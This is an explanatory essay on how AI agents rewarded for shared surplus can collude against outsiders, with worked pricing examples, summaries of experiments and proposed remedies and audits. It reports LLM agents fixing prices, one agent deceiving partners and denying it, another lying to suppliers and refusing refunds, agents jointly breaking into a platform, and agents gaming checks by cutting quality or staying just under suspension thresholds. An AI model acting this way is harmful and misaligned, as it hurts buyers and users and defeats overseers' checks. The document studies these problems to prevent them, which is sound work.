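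High prices alone do not show that agents are colluding tacitly. Agents may settle on a high price because they stopped experimenting before finding that a lower one would earn more. To tell the difference, a researcher can force one agent to cut its price and watch the others. If they cut their own prices for a while and then return to the old level, they have learned to punish price cuts.

### Why profit-seeking agents can already collude

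Sellers that meet repeatedly can sustain high prices even if each cares only about its own profit. Suppose each of the two sellers offers 30 units per round until the other offers more, then switches to 40 for good. Offering 30 earns each seller 1,800 per round. The best way to cheat is to offer 45, which earns 2,025 once and 1,600 per round afterwards.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, holding back is worth 1,800/0.1 = 18,000, and cheating is worth 2,025 + 0.9 × 1,600/0.1 = 16,425. Holding back is better whenever γ is above about 0.53. Always offering 40 is also an equilibrium, so collusion is possible in theory, but agents won't necessarily learn it.

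Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple agents can learn to collude. They had two Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and each learned only from its own profits. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price.

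*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) includes a similar market as a special case of its simulations. The programs charged an average price of 1.70, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47, and captured roughly 80% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought.

Researchers still disagree about how much such results reflect strategy and how much they reflect poor exploration or the learning rule itself. Lee also cites real-world evidence from a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

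### What a surplus term would add

The agents in these experiments received only their own profit. Suppose a designer adds β times the sellers' surplus to each seller's reward, perhaps because one company trains pricing agents for several competing shops. In the two-seller market, each agent's best choice, given that the other chooses the same way, is then to offer

q = 120(1 + β)/(3 + 4β).

| Weight β | Units sold | Price | Sellers' surplus | Change for buyers | Change in total |
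|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 48 | +256 | −608 | −352 |
| 3 | 64 | 56 | +384 | −1,152 | −768 |
| Approaching infinity | 60 | 60 | +400 | −1,400 | −1,000 |

These figures come from a single round. Agents that care only about their own profit need repeated play and a credible punishment to keep prices high. An agent with a surplus term limits its sales without either, because selling more would lower its own reward.

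Even a small weight can hurt buyers. When sellers can choose only 30 or 40 units, they do not both switch until β is large enough, but when they can choose any quantity, every positive β raises the price. High weights are especially wasteful, since going from β = 3 to an extremely large β adds only 16 to the sellers' surplus and costs the buyers 248.

This argument is an inference from the formula, because none of the pricing experiments described here trained sellers on a surplus term. Related evidence supports it: in the apple-harvesting game that Willis and colleagues used, sharing rewards taught agents not to overpick. Learning to hold back apples to protect a shared harvest is similar to learning to hold back goods to protect a shared price, although the harvesting game has no buyers who go without.

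### The profit-gain index

Researchers usually measure how far sellers have colluded with the profit-gain index:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ).

Here π̄ is the sellers' average profit, πᴺ is what each would earn in the competitive equilibrium, and πᴹ is what each would earn if they acted as a monopoly. The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by the number of sellers turns the averages into totals. The numerator is then the sellers' cooperative surplus, with the competitive equilibrium as the non-cooperative baseline, and the denominator is the largest surplus they could achieve. If the two sellers offer 72 units, their surplus is 256 out of a possible 400, so the index is 0.64.

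The profit-gain index is therefore a normalised cooperative surplus. Both benchmarks are constants, so training sellers to maximise the index is the same as giving them a team reward. A designer who did this would be rewarding the quantity that economists use to detect collusion.

The index also doesn't reliably show how buyers fare, because sellers can make the same profit from many cheap sales or a few expensive ones.

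| Units sold | Price | Sellers' profit | Profit-gain index | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 |
| 72 | 48 | 3,456 | 0.64 | 2,592 |
| 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 1 | 1,800 |
| 48 | 72 | 3,456 | 0.64 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 800 |

In the last row, the index is 0, as under competition, but buyers gain only a quarter as much. Sellers that know the demand curve would not charge 80, since they could earn more at 60. Agents that have to find the right price by experiment may well set it too high.

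### Markets of mixed language models

Lee's experiment shows that this happens. Four language-model agents each ran a firm in a simulated market for 200 rounds, with instructions to maximise their own firm's long-run profit. They could see recent prices but could not send messages or see the demand formula. Lee tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four providers, running each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

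The table shows some of the combinations. In the last column, 1 means buyers did as well as at the competitive price, 0 means as badly as under a monopoly, and a negative number means worse than under a monopoly.

| Firms run by | Profit-gain index | Average price | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
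| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |

The last two markets have almost the same profit-gain index. In the mixed market, buyers did nearly as well as under competition, while in the all-GPT market they did slightly worse than under a monopoly. GPT agents' prices often drifted far above the monopoly level, which drove away so many buyers that the sellers lost money too. An auditor looking only at profits would have classified both markets as competitive. Lee recommends reporting prices alongside the index.

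The surplus can be negative even when agents believe they are cooperating. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm kept its opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half of the competitive profit, yet the agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Both the firms and the buyers would have been better off if the firms had competed.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent high prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results depended heavily on which models took part. Gemini opened with the highest price and its markets tended to settle high, but its partners often gained more from this than it did. When two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that small difference gave the DeepSeek firms an index of 0.87 and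 the Gemini firms 0.59. The agent with the largest share of the surplus is therefore not necessarily the one that raised the price.

It is less clear whether all these markets were colluding in the economist's sense. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time after a rival newly undercut it, and Claude only 18%. Such weak punishment would not deter a determined rival. The prices may have stayed high because the agents had largely stopped looking for more profitable ones, though buyers pay the same high prices either way.

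### Agents that agree on prices

Agents that can write to each other may collude openly. In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Each is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its own balance.

In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the model congratulated itself on its coordination. Inc. quotes a message in which the model told a rival that it was already coordinating with the agent run by GPT-5.2. The model also acted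 against its partners, steering competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denying doing so.

Later models varied widely in how often they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a separate set of business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than twice as high, so more contact explains only part of the difference.

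Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. The instructions still rewarded collusion just as much, so the change probably came from the model's training. This suggests that developers can reduce collusion without changing the market.

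An agent that refuses to join a cartel can still harm outsiders. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers, in one case claiming to have paid its previous supplier about a fifth less than it really had. It also refused refunds to customers.

These games show that language models can explicitly fix prices when instructed to maximise their own profit. They provide less evidence about the size of the surplus, because measuring it would require running the same games without a cartel. The published results also do not include an estimate of what the simulated customers lost.

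### A platform and its sellers against buyers

Platforms, like sellers, can gain at buyers' expense. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated an online shop with six sellers, a platform that ranks their products, and an AI agent that shops on behalf of buyers. The platform could rank products by quality, by how much the sellers bid for a good position, or by a mix of both. Sellers chose their bids and how manipulatively to describe their products. The platform and the sellers used Q-learning and did not communicate.

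The shopping agent followed a fixed formula that included biases measured in real language models, such as favouring products near the top of a list. Affonso measured a buyer's gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged over 100 trials.

| Who learns | Buyer's gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
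| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects were independent, the buyer would lose 17.4% (27.0% − 9.6%). The actual loss was 37.1%, so 19.7 percentage points of it appeared only when both sides learned. The surplus formula also subtracts separate results from a joint one, but here the difference is extra harm to the buyer.

The platform's ranking explains the interaction. When it ranks by quality, the best products appear first. Their sellers also have the highest margins and can spend the most on persuasive descriptions, so the descriptions steer the shopping agent towards good products. When the platform sells the top positions, the seller of a poor product can buy the position where a manipulative description works best. In that case, the worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

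In a further test, Affonso fixed the weight that the platform gave to bids. The sellers' learning usually helped buyers at every tested weight up to 0.67. At a weight of 1, where quality no longer affected the ranking, learning harmed buyers in all 100 trials. The effect must switch from help to harm between those two weights, but the test does not show how suddenly.

This is collusion in the sense that the platform and the sellers gain by taking from outsiders, though an economist might hesitate to use the word because neither side watches or punishes the other. Each finds it profitable to exploit the shopping agent. Rewarding their joint surplus would strengthen that incentive, since each would also gain from the other's exploitation. The size of the harm depends on the biases assumed in the shopping agent. The effect disappeared when Affonso removed them, so a better shopping agent would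 protect buyers even if the platform and sellers kept the same rewards.

### When coordination lowers prices

Coordination between sellers can also help buyers if it reduces a cost that competition had driven up, such as advertising. Suppose each of the two sellers has to spend 45 on advertising per unit sold, only because the other does too. The table compares three cases: the sellers compete, they collude on both price and advertising, or they drop the advertising but still compete on price.

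| | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Advertising revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on both | 70 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,250 | 4,750 |
| Collude on both | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 0 | 5,400 |
| Compete on price only | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 | 6,400 |

Collusion now lowers the price from 70 to 60 and makes both sellers and buyers better off, although the company that sells the advertising loses 2,250. In this market, colluding on both price and advertising lowers the price whenever competition would push advertising costs above 30 per unit. But buyers would gain far more if the sellers stopped advertising and kept competing on price. Buyers benefit only because advertising costs fall, and collusion on price takes away most of that benefit.

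Zhao and Berman study a more realistic version, in which two Q-learning sellers set a price and also bid for a sponsored position at the top of a search page. Some shoppers look only at that position, while the rest compare both products. If every shopper compares both, the sellers learn to charge more than the competitive price, as in earlier experiments. As more shoppers look only at the top position, it becomes more valuable to win, and competitive sellers would raise both their bids and their prices. The learning agents bid less than competitive sellers would, and when enough shoppers look only at the top position, the agents also charge less.

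Zhao and Berman also compare full competition with full collusion mathematically. As the share of shoppers who see only the top position grows, the competitive price rises and the fully collusive price falls. They prove that the two prices cross, so beyond some share, even sellers that maximise their joint profit would charge less than competing ones. They expect learning agents to reach prices between these two extremes. This expectation is reasonable and their simulations support it, but the proof does not cover learning.

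The platform does not necessarily lose either. It earns less from advertising, but it takes a commission on every sale, and lower prices increase sales. When many shoppers look only at the top position, the extra commission can outweigh the lost advertising revenue. If the platform wants more of the gain, raising its commission works better than setting a higher minimum bid, which only encourages the agents to keep their bids low.

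Zhao and Berman looked for the same pattern on Amazon, using 2,382 popular search terms and more than 2 million products. Heavier use of pricing algorithms was associated with higher prices where shoppers compared many products and with lower prices where they looked at few. They had to infer which sellers used algorithms from how closely their prices tracked the market average, but prices can also move together because of shared costs. The data are consistent with their explanation but can't establish that algorithms caused the difference.

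The sellers' surplus would be positive whether their coordination raised or lowered prices, so a designer cannot tell which happened without measuring the gains or losses of buyers and, in the advertising case, of the platform.

### Exclusion and collusion outside markets

Dafoe and colleagues warned in their 2020 research agenda that better cooperation can itself cause harm, both by hurting those excluded from the cooperating group and by weakening competition that benefits society. Exclusion can do harm even where no prices are involved. If two delivery robots learn to hold a lift for each other, their measured surplus rises with each lift they hold because they both save time, but every other robot in the building waits longer.

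*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists three main ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. More cooperation reduces the first two but can make collusion worse. A designer who adds a surplus term to reduce miscoordination or conflict may therefore cause collusion, especially if the tests cover only the agents' own results.

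Cooperation among agents can harm outsiders in settings other than markets. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described how AI agents had jointly broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The same conflict can arise when one agent checks another's work. Suppose one agent writes code and a second reviews it, and each receives 1 point for every change the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer accepts a faulty change, the user loses 10 points. The pair's surplus is 2, but the user and the agents together are 8 points worse off. The pair earns most when the reviewer accepts everything, so a reward for cooperation between them would train the reviewer to accept faulty changes.

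## Counting outsiders in the reward and auditing the result

The most direct way to stop agents from gaining at outsiders' expense is to add the outsiders' gains and losses to the reward. The surplus term becomes

G = insiders' surplus + w × change in outsiders' payoffs,

where w is a weight that the designer sets. With w = 0 outsiders do not count, and with w = 1 they count as much as insiders. In the code-review example, accepting a faulty change earns the two agents 2 points and costs the user 10, so it is worth 2 − 10w to the pair. Accepting it stops paying once w exceeds 0.2.

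### How large the weight must be

Other cases need a much larger weight. Suppose the two sellers from the price-fixing example jointly maximise their profit plus w times the buyers' gain. They choose the total quantity Q that maximises

Q × (120 − Q) + w × Q²/2,

which is Q = 120/(2 − w).

| Weight w | Units sold | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
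| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

At w = 0.5 the sellers offer 80 units, the same as when they compete, and any lower weight leaves buyers worse off than competition would. The threshold is the same when each seller's reward is its own profit plus β × G. With β = 0.5, the sellers offer 72 units if w = 0, 80 if w = 0.5 and 90 if w = 1.

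For n competing sellers, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so ten sellers need a weight of 0.9. With a weight of 0.5, ten sellers acting together would cut their output from 109 units to 80.

A weight that protects buyers also removes the sellers' whole surplus, because sellers in this market can gain from coordinating quantities only at the buyers' expense. They would still have a reason to improve the product together, since that benefits both sides. The total is highest at w = 1, but the price falls to the cost of production. Sellers with any fixed costs would lose money, so few owners would accept that weight.

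### The Price of Cooperation

A designer can also leave the reward alone and measure whether cooperation helps or harms. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, propose an index for this. They study organisations that train a shared model without handing over their data, and that may form coalitions while doing so. The Price of Cooperation is the relative change in welfare W when a coalition forms:

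PoC = (W with the coalition − W without it) / |W without it|.

A positive value means that the cooperation is beneficial, and a negative value means that it is harmful. The sign depends on whose payoffs W includes, as the two sellers show:

| Whose payoffs count | Competing | Acting as one | Price of Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 3,200 | 3,600 | +12.5% |
| Buyers | 3,200 | 1,800 | −43.8% |
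| Sellers and buyers | 6,400 | 5,400 | −15.6% |

The score also depends on the baseline. In the advertising example, colluding on both price and advertising scores +13.7% compared with full competition, but −15.6% compared with sellers that stop advertising and still compete on price.

The index is undefined when welfare without the coalition is zero, for example when two robot arms can lift a bar only together. When that welfare is close to zero, the index can be a very large percentage, so a report should also give the absolute change. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the index by running a simulation with and without the coalition. Records from a live system, such as those from before and after a rule change, can also help, but they give only rough bounds.

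### Charging agents for harm

Economists call an uncompensated effect on third parties an externality. The classic remedy for a harmful one is a Pigouvian tax, which *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes as a charge equal to the extra cost an action imposes on others. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator cuts its partner's payoff from 3 to 0. A charge of 3 reduces the defector's payoff from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

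Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, train a separate planner to set such charges. At each step the planner observes the state and all the agents' actions, then chooses a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance share δᵢ for each agent. Agent i's reward changes by

Fᵢ = −θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ,

so the agent pays a fraction of its own reward and receives a share of everything collected. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, and its training also penalises any imbalance between taxes and allowances.

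In Escape Room, one of the tests, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, each taking a penalty of 1. Ordinary selfish agents failed completely. With the planner, the agents learned to escape in a single step and reached the best possible total under the game's rules, 9 for two agents and 8 for three. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, the planner heavily taxed two full-time apple pickers and gave extra reward to a full-time cleaner, while the other two agents split their time between the jobs.

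A designer who calculates the charge directly can set it too low. Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the fall in the group's total. Defecting against a cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 5, so a charge based on this definition would be 1. The defector would be left with 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so it would still defect. The charge must cover the partner's full loss of 3, without deducting the defector's gain of 2. The planner can avoid this error because it learns whichever rates raise the total.

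The planner counts only the agents' own rewards, which is dangerous when outsiders are affected. If the two competing sellers offer 40 units each and seller 1 adds one more, the price falls by about 1. Seller 2 loses about 40 and the buyers gain about 80. A planner that counts only the sellers would tax the extra unit, teaching the sellers to collude. If it also counted the buyers, it would subsidise the extra unit.

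The pivot charge in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar gap. An agent pays the difference between the best total the others could reach without it and the total they reach with it. If robot A reports that using a lift now is worth 10 and robot B reports 7, A gets the lift and pays 7. A visitor who is also waiting but cannot submit a report adds nothing to the charge.

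Charges also don't compensate anyone by themselves. *The AI Layoff Trap* models firms that replace workers with AI and finds that a tax returned to the firms in equal lump sums can restore their profits to the cooperative level, but the displaced workers get nothing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that if the charge is too low, part of the harm remains unpriced.

A charge for harm can reduce it only if agents can respond to the charge. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that followed mostly fixed scripts and charged both parties to each interaction for its expected harm. As the rate rose from 0 to 1, total welfare fell from 262 to −67 while the rate of harm stayed at 0.315. Much of that fall comes from how welfare counts the harm. With no charge, the agents' payoffs omit it, and at a rate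 of 1 it is deducted in full from both parties' payoffs and so counted twice. At 0.5, where it is counted once, welfare was still 97. In a separate simulation at the full rate, where the system could also adapt which interactions it accepted, harm fell by 34% and welfare recovered substantially. Reinforcement learners adapt, so a test with scripted agents probably understates what a charge can achieve.

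### Penalties in markets of language models

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on pairs of pricing agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. The agents set prices for 300 rounds and could not communicate. The table covers the prompt that produced the highest prices, one that told the agents not to undermine profitability. The index works like the profit-gain index but uses prices instead of profits.

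| Remedy | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Charge for accumulated overpricing | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

The charge works like expected damages in a lawsuit. Each round, the regulator takes the amount by which the seller's price exceeds the competitive level and multiplies it by the number of units the seller sold. It adds 15% of the result to a running total, which otherwise shrinks by 10% per round. The seller then loses that total multiplied by a detection probability, which rises when prices stay high or increase. The agents did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits.

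The formula implies that steady monopoly pricing would be less profitable than competition. Each seller would earn about 33.7 per round and lose 16.3 to the charge, leaving 17.4, compared with 22.3 under competition. But if both priced halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, each would keep about 26.6 after the charge. Garra's agents did not settle there, but agents trained for longer against the same charge might. Before using such a charge, a designer should calculate the profit left after it at every price, because a charge that deters the worst collusion may leave a milder form profitable.

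The third seller drew its prices from a narrow range around the old competitive price. It lowered the competitive benchmark from 1.47 to 1.39, and the two agents priced below that. This remedy changes the market itself, which a regulator can't always do. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because it rests on seven runs per condition and one model.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also found that enforcement worked better than instructions. In its experiment, pairs of language models chose quantities of two products. Without intervention, the models tended to divide the market by each specialising in one product. A monitoring program checked for signs of this and imposed warnings, then fines, then suspension, though firms that changed course could return to good standing. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs per condition.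 A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement.

The paper gives a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ gain from colluding,

where p is the probability that the monitor acts and S is the cost of the sanction. Each of the two sellers in the running example gains 200 per round by colluding. If the monitor catches it 10% of the time, the sanction must cost at least 2,000. The condition requires an estimate of the sellers' gain but not of the buyers' loss, which is usually harder to measure.

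Penalties can also discourage useful cooperation. Kim and colleagues describe a range of penalties strong enough to deter harmful behaviour but weak enough to leave beneficial cooperation worthwhile. They state that the lower limit of this range never exceeds the upper one, but their assumptions do not guarantee it. Suppose a harmful act earns 10, a helpful one earns 2, and the monitor flags both equally often. Any penalty large enough to deter the harmful act would then also deter the helpful one. A usable range exists only if the monitor can tell the two apart well enough.

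### Rules set by a platform

A platform can change which behaviour is profitable without changing the sellers' reward functions. In an early example, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a simulated shop to decide which of two Q-learning sellers to show to buyers. The shop set a price threshold and hid any seller that charged more. Its reward was consumer surplus, the buyers' gain.

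Training had to account for how the sellers would adapt to each rule, so in every episode they first learned for 50,000 steps while the shop received no reward. The shop then received the consumer surplus over the next 30 steps as its reward. With this method, consumer surplus came close to its maximum of about 0.94, and both sellers stayed visible at the lowest prices. When the shop was rewarded at every step while the sellers were still learning, it did no better than the best earlier hand-written rule.

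The platform's objective in this experiment covered only buyers' interests. A real platform earns commissions and advertising fees, and as Affonso's simulated shop showed, it may do better by helping sellers exploit buyers. Someone else may therefore have to set the platform's objective.

### Outsiders who are hard to count

All of these remedies depend on knowing who is affected and by how much. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, offer a way to include people whose identity or goals the designer doesn't know. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an additional reward of

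α × Σ P(V) × V(s′),

where each V is a possible measure of how well someone could do from that state, P(V) is its probability, and α is the weight on others. (Discounting is left out here.) Suppose a robot can return a borrowed tool at a cost of 1, and there is a 20% chance that someone will need it later and lose 10 without it. With α = 1, returning the tool is worth 2, so the robot returns it. At a 5% chance it is worth only 0.5, so the robot keeps the tool.

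The paper also describes a version that considers only the worst case. The robot would then return the tool however small the chance that someone needs it. This protects against rare disasters but lets far-fetched possibilities determine what the robot does. Neither version helps a person whose needs fit none of the possibilities the designer listed.

Discounted rewards give little weight to harm that arrives late. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 100 that comes 50 steps later counts as only about 0.5, and a loss after the episode ends doesn't count at all. Adding a final reward for the state the agent leaves behind helps, but if that reward is negative, the agent may avoid it by never finishing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards an agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable. On its own, this would also give the agent a reason to interfere with events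 it did not cause if they make those tasks harder. The paper prevents this by comparing the result with what would have happened under a baseline policy.

When nobody can observe outsiders' payoffs, the designer must use a proxy, and agents may learn to satisfy only the proxy. Price is a poor proxy for buyers' gain when sellers can also lower quality. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's simulations, an agent cut its costs by 98% and let quality decline while passing every pass-or-fail check. In another, agents kept their harm just below the level that would get them suspended. That scenario had the highest welfare of the seven tested (355), but a higher rate of harm than the baseline (0.353 against 0.300). Continuous measures revealed both problems. Auditors should also use some measures that never enter the reward.

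Adding up outsiders' results can hide a serious loss. If three outsiders change by +30, 0 and −20, the sum is +10. Rewarding the smallest gain, here −20, would reveal the loss. The harm-only term in *Be Considerate*, which gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start, would also reveal it if applied to each outsider separately, giving 0 + 0 − 20 = −20. Applied to the three as a group, it gives 0 because the gain outweighs the loss.

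### Should agents be forbidden to harm anyone?

A stricter rule would veto any action that leaves an outsider worse off, whatever others gain. With a weight of 1, the two code-review agents could accept a change that leaves the user worse off by 10 if they gained 11, even though the user never agreed to that trade. A veto prevents this, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much gain justifies how much harm.

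However, fair competition harms rivals. If a third seller joins the two competing sellers, all three sell 30 units each at a price of 30.

| | Two competing sellers | Three competing sellers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original sellers | 3,200 | 1,800 | −1,400 |
| New seller | 0 | 900 | +900 |
| Buyers | 3,200 | 4,050 | +850 |
| **Total** | **6,400** | **6,750** | **+350** |

The original sellers lose 1,400 when the newcomer enters, the same amount buyers lose when those sellers collude. A general veto would therefore block the newcomer and keep prices high. Counting everyone equally gives the right answer in both cases, because the total rises by 350 when the newcomer enters and falls by 1,000 when the sellers collude.

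A veto is more workable if it covers particular means of causing harm, such as deception, unauthorised access, physical danger and agreements to restrict supply. It would then block sellers who collude to gain by withdrawing offers, but not a new seller who takes business by making buyers a better offer. The designer can assign weights to other losses and limit how much any one group may lose. The veto also needs a minimum probability of harm, because almost every action carries some risk.

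### An audit before deployment

The designer should set the audit's limits before training, preferably with people who do not profit from the surplus. Suppose the two sellers have trained with β = 0.5 and no weight on buyers.

1. List everyone affected. The simplest method is to follow each type of action and ask who pays, waits, loses business or bears a risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this for an agent that orders supplies, and finds effects on the vendor, its rivals, the manufacturer and, if the product affects safety, the workers who use it. The system should also record which information and permissions led to each action, because otherwise nobody can trace a harm to its cause. Stop if a group could suffer serious harm and the designer has no way to measure it.

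2. Report gains and losses for each group, along with the worst individual results within it. Here the buyers lose more than twice what the sellers gain. Stop if the total falls, if any group loses more than its limit, or if the agents used a forbidden means. Noisy results should not get the benefit of the doubt. If the limit is a loss of 20 and the estimate is a gain of 5, give or take 40, the system has not passed.

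3. Compare with a run without the surplus term, using the same training time, computation and random seeds. Stop if outsiders do worse with the term, unless they are rivals who lose only because customers have a better offer. Stop also if the surplus rises but the insiders' actual output doesn't, since the agents may be lowering their own baseline. Selfish agents can learn to collude as well, so two runs with equally high prices prove little. Where possible, compare both with a calculated competitive result.

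4. Change who is present. Replace some of the agents, add a competitor, and bring in outsiders whom the reward does not count. If a third seller joins and the original two still act as one, the price settles at 40. Three competing sellers would charge 30. Stop if the price stays clearly above the recalculated competitive level, or if the agents treat people well only when the reward counts them.

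5. Test on markets or tasks that the agents did not meet in training. Brero and colleagues trained their shop with sellers whose costs were 1, then raised the costs to 1.38 and 1.67. A rule with one fixed threshold, which had worked almost perfectly, now gave buyers no surplus at all, because sellers could not cover their costs at the prices it allowed. A rule that adjusted to current prices held up much better after training in which 40% of the test prices were random. Stop if outsiders fall below their limit under any conditions that the system is likely to meet.

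Agents that keep learning after deployment can drift from the behaviour that passed the audit. The designer should keep reporting results by group and repeat the comparison without the surplus term whenever the agents, the reward or the market changes substantially.
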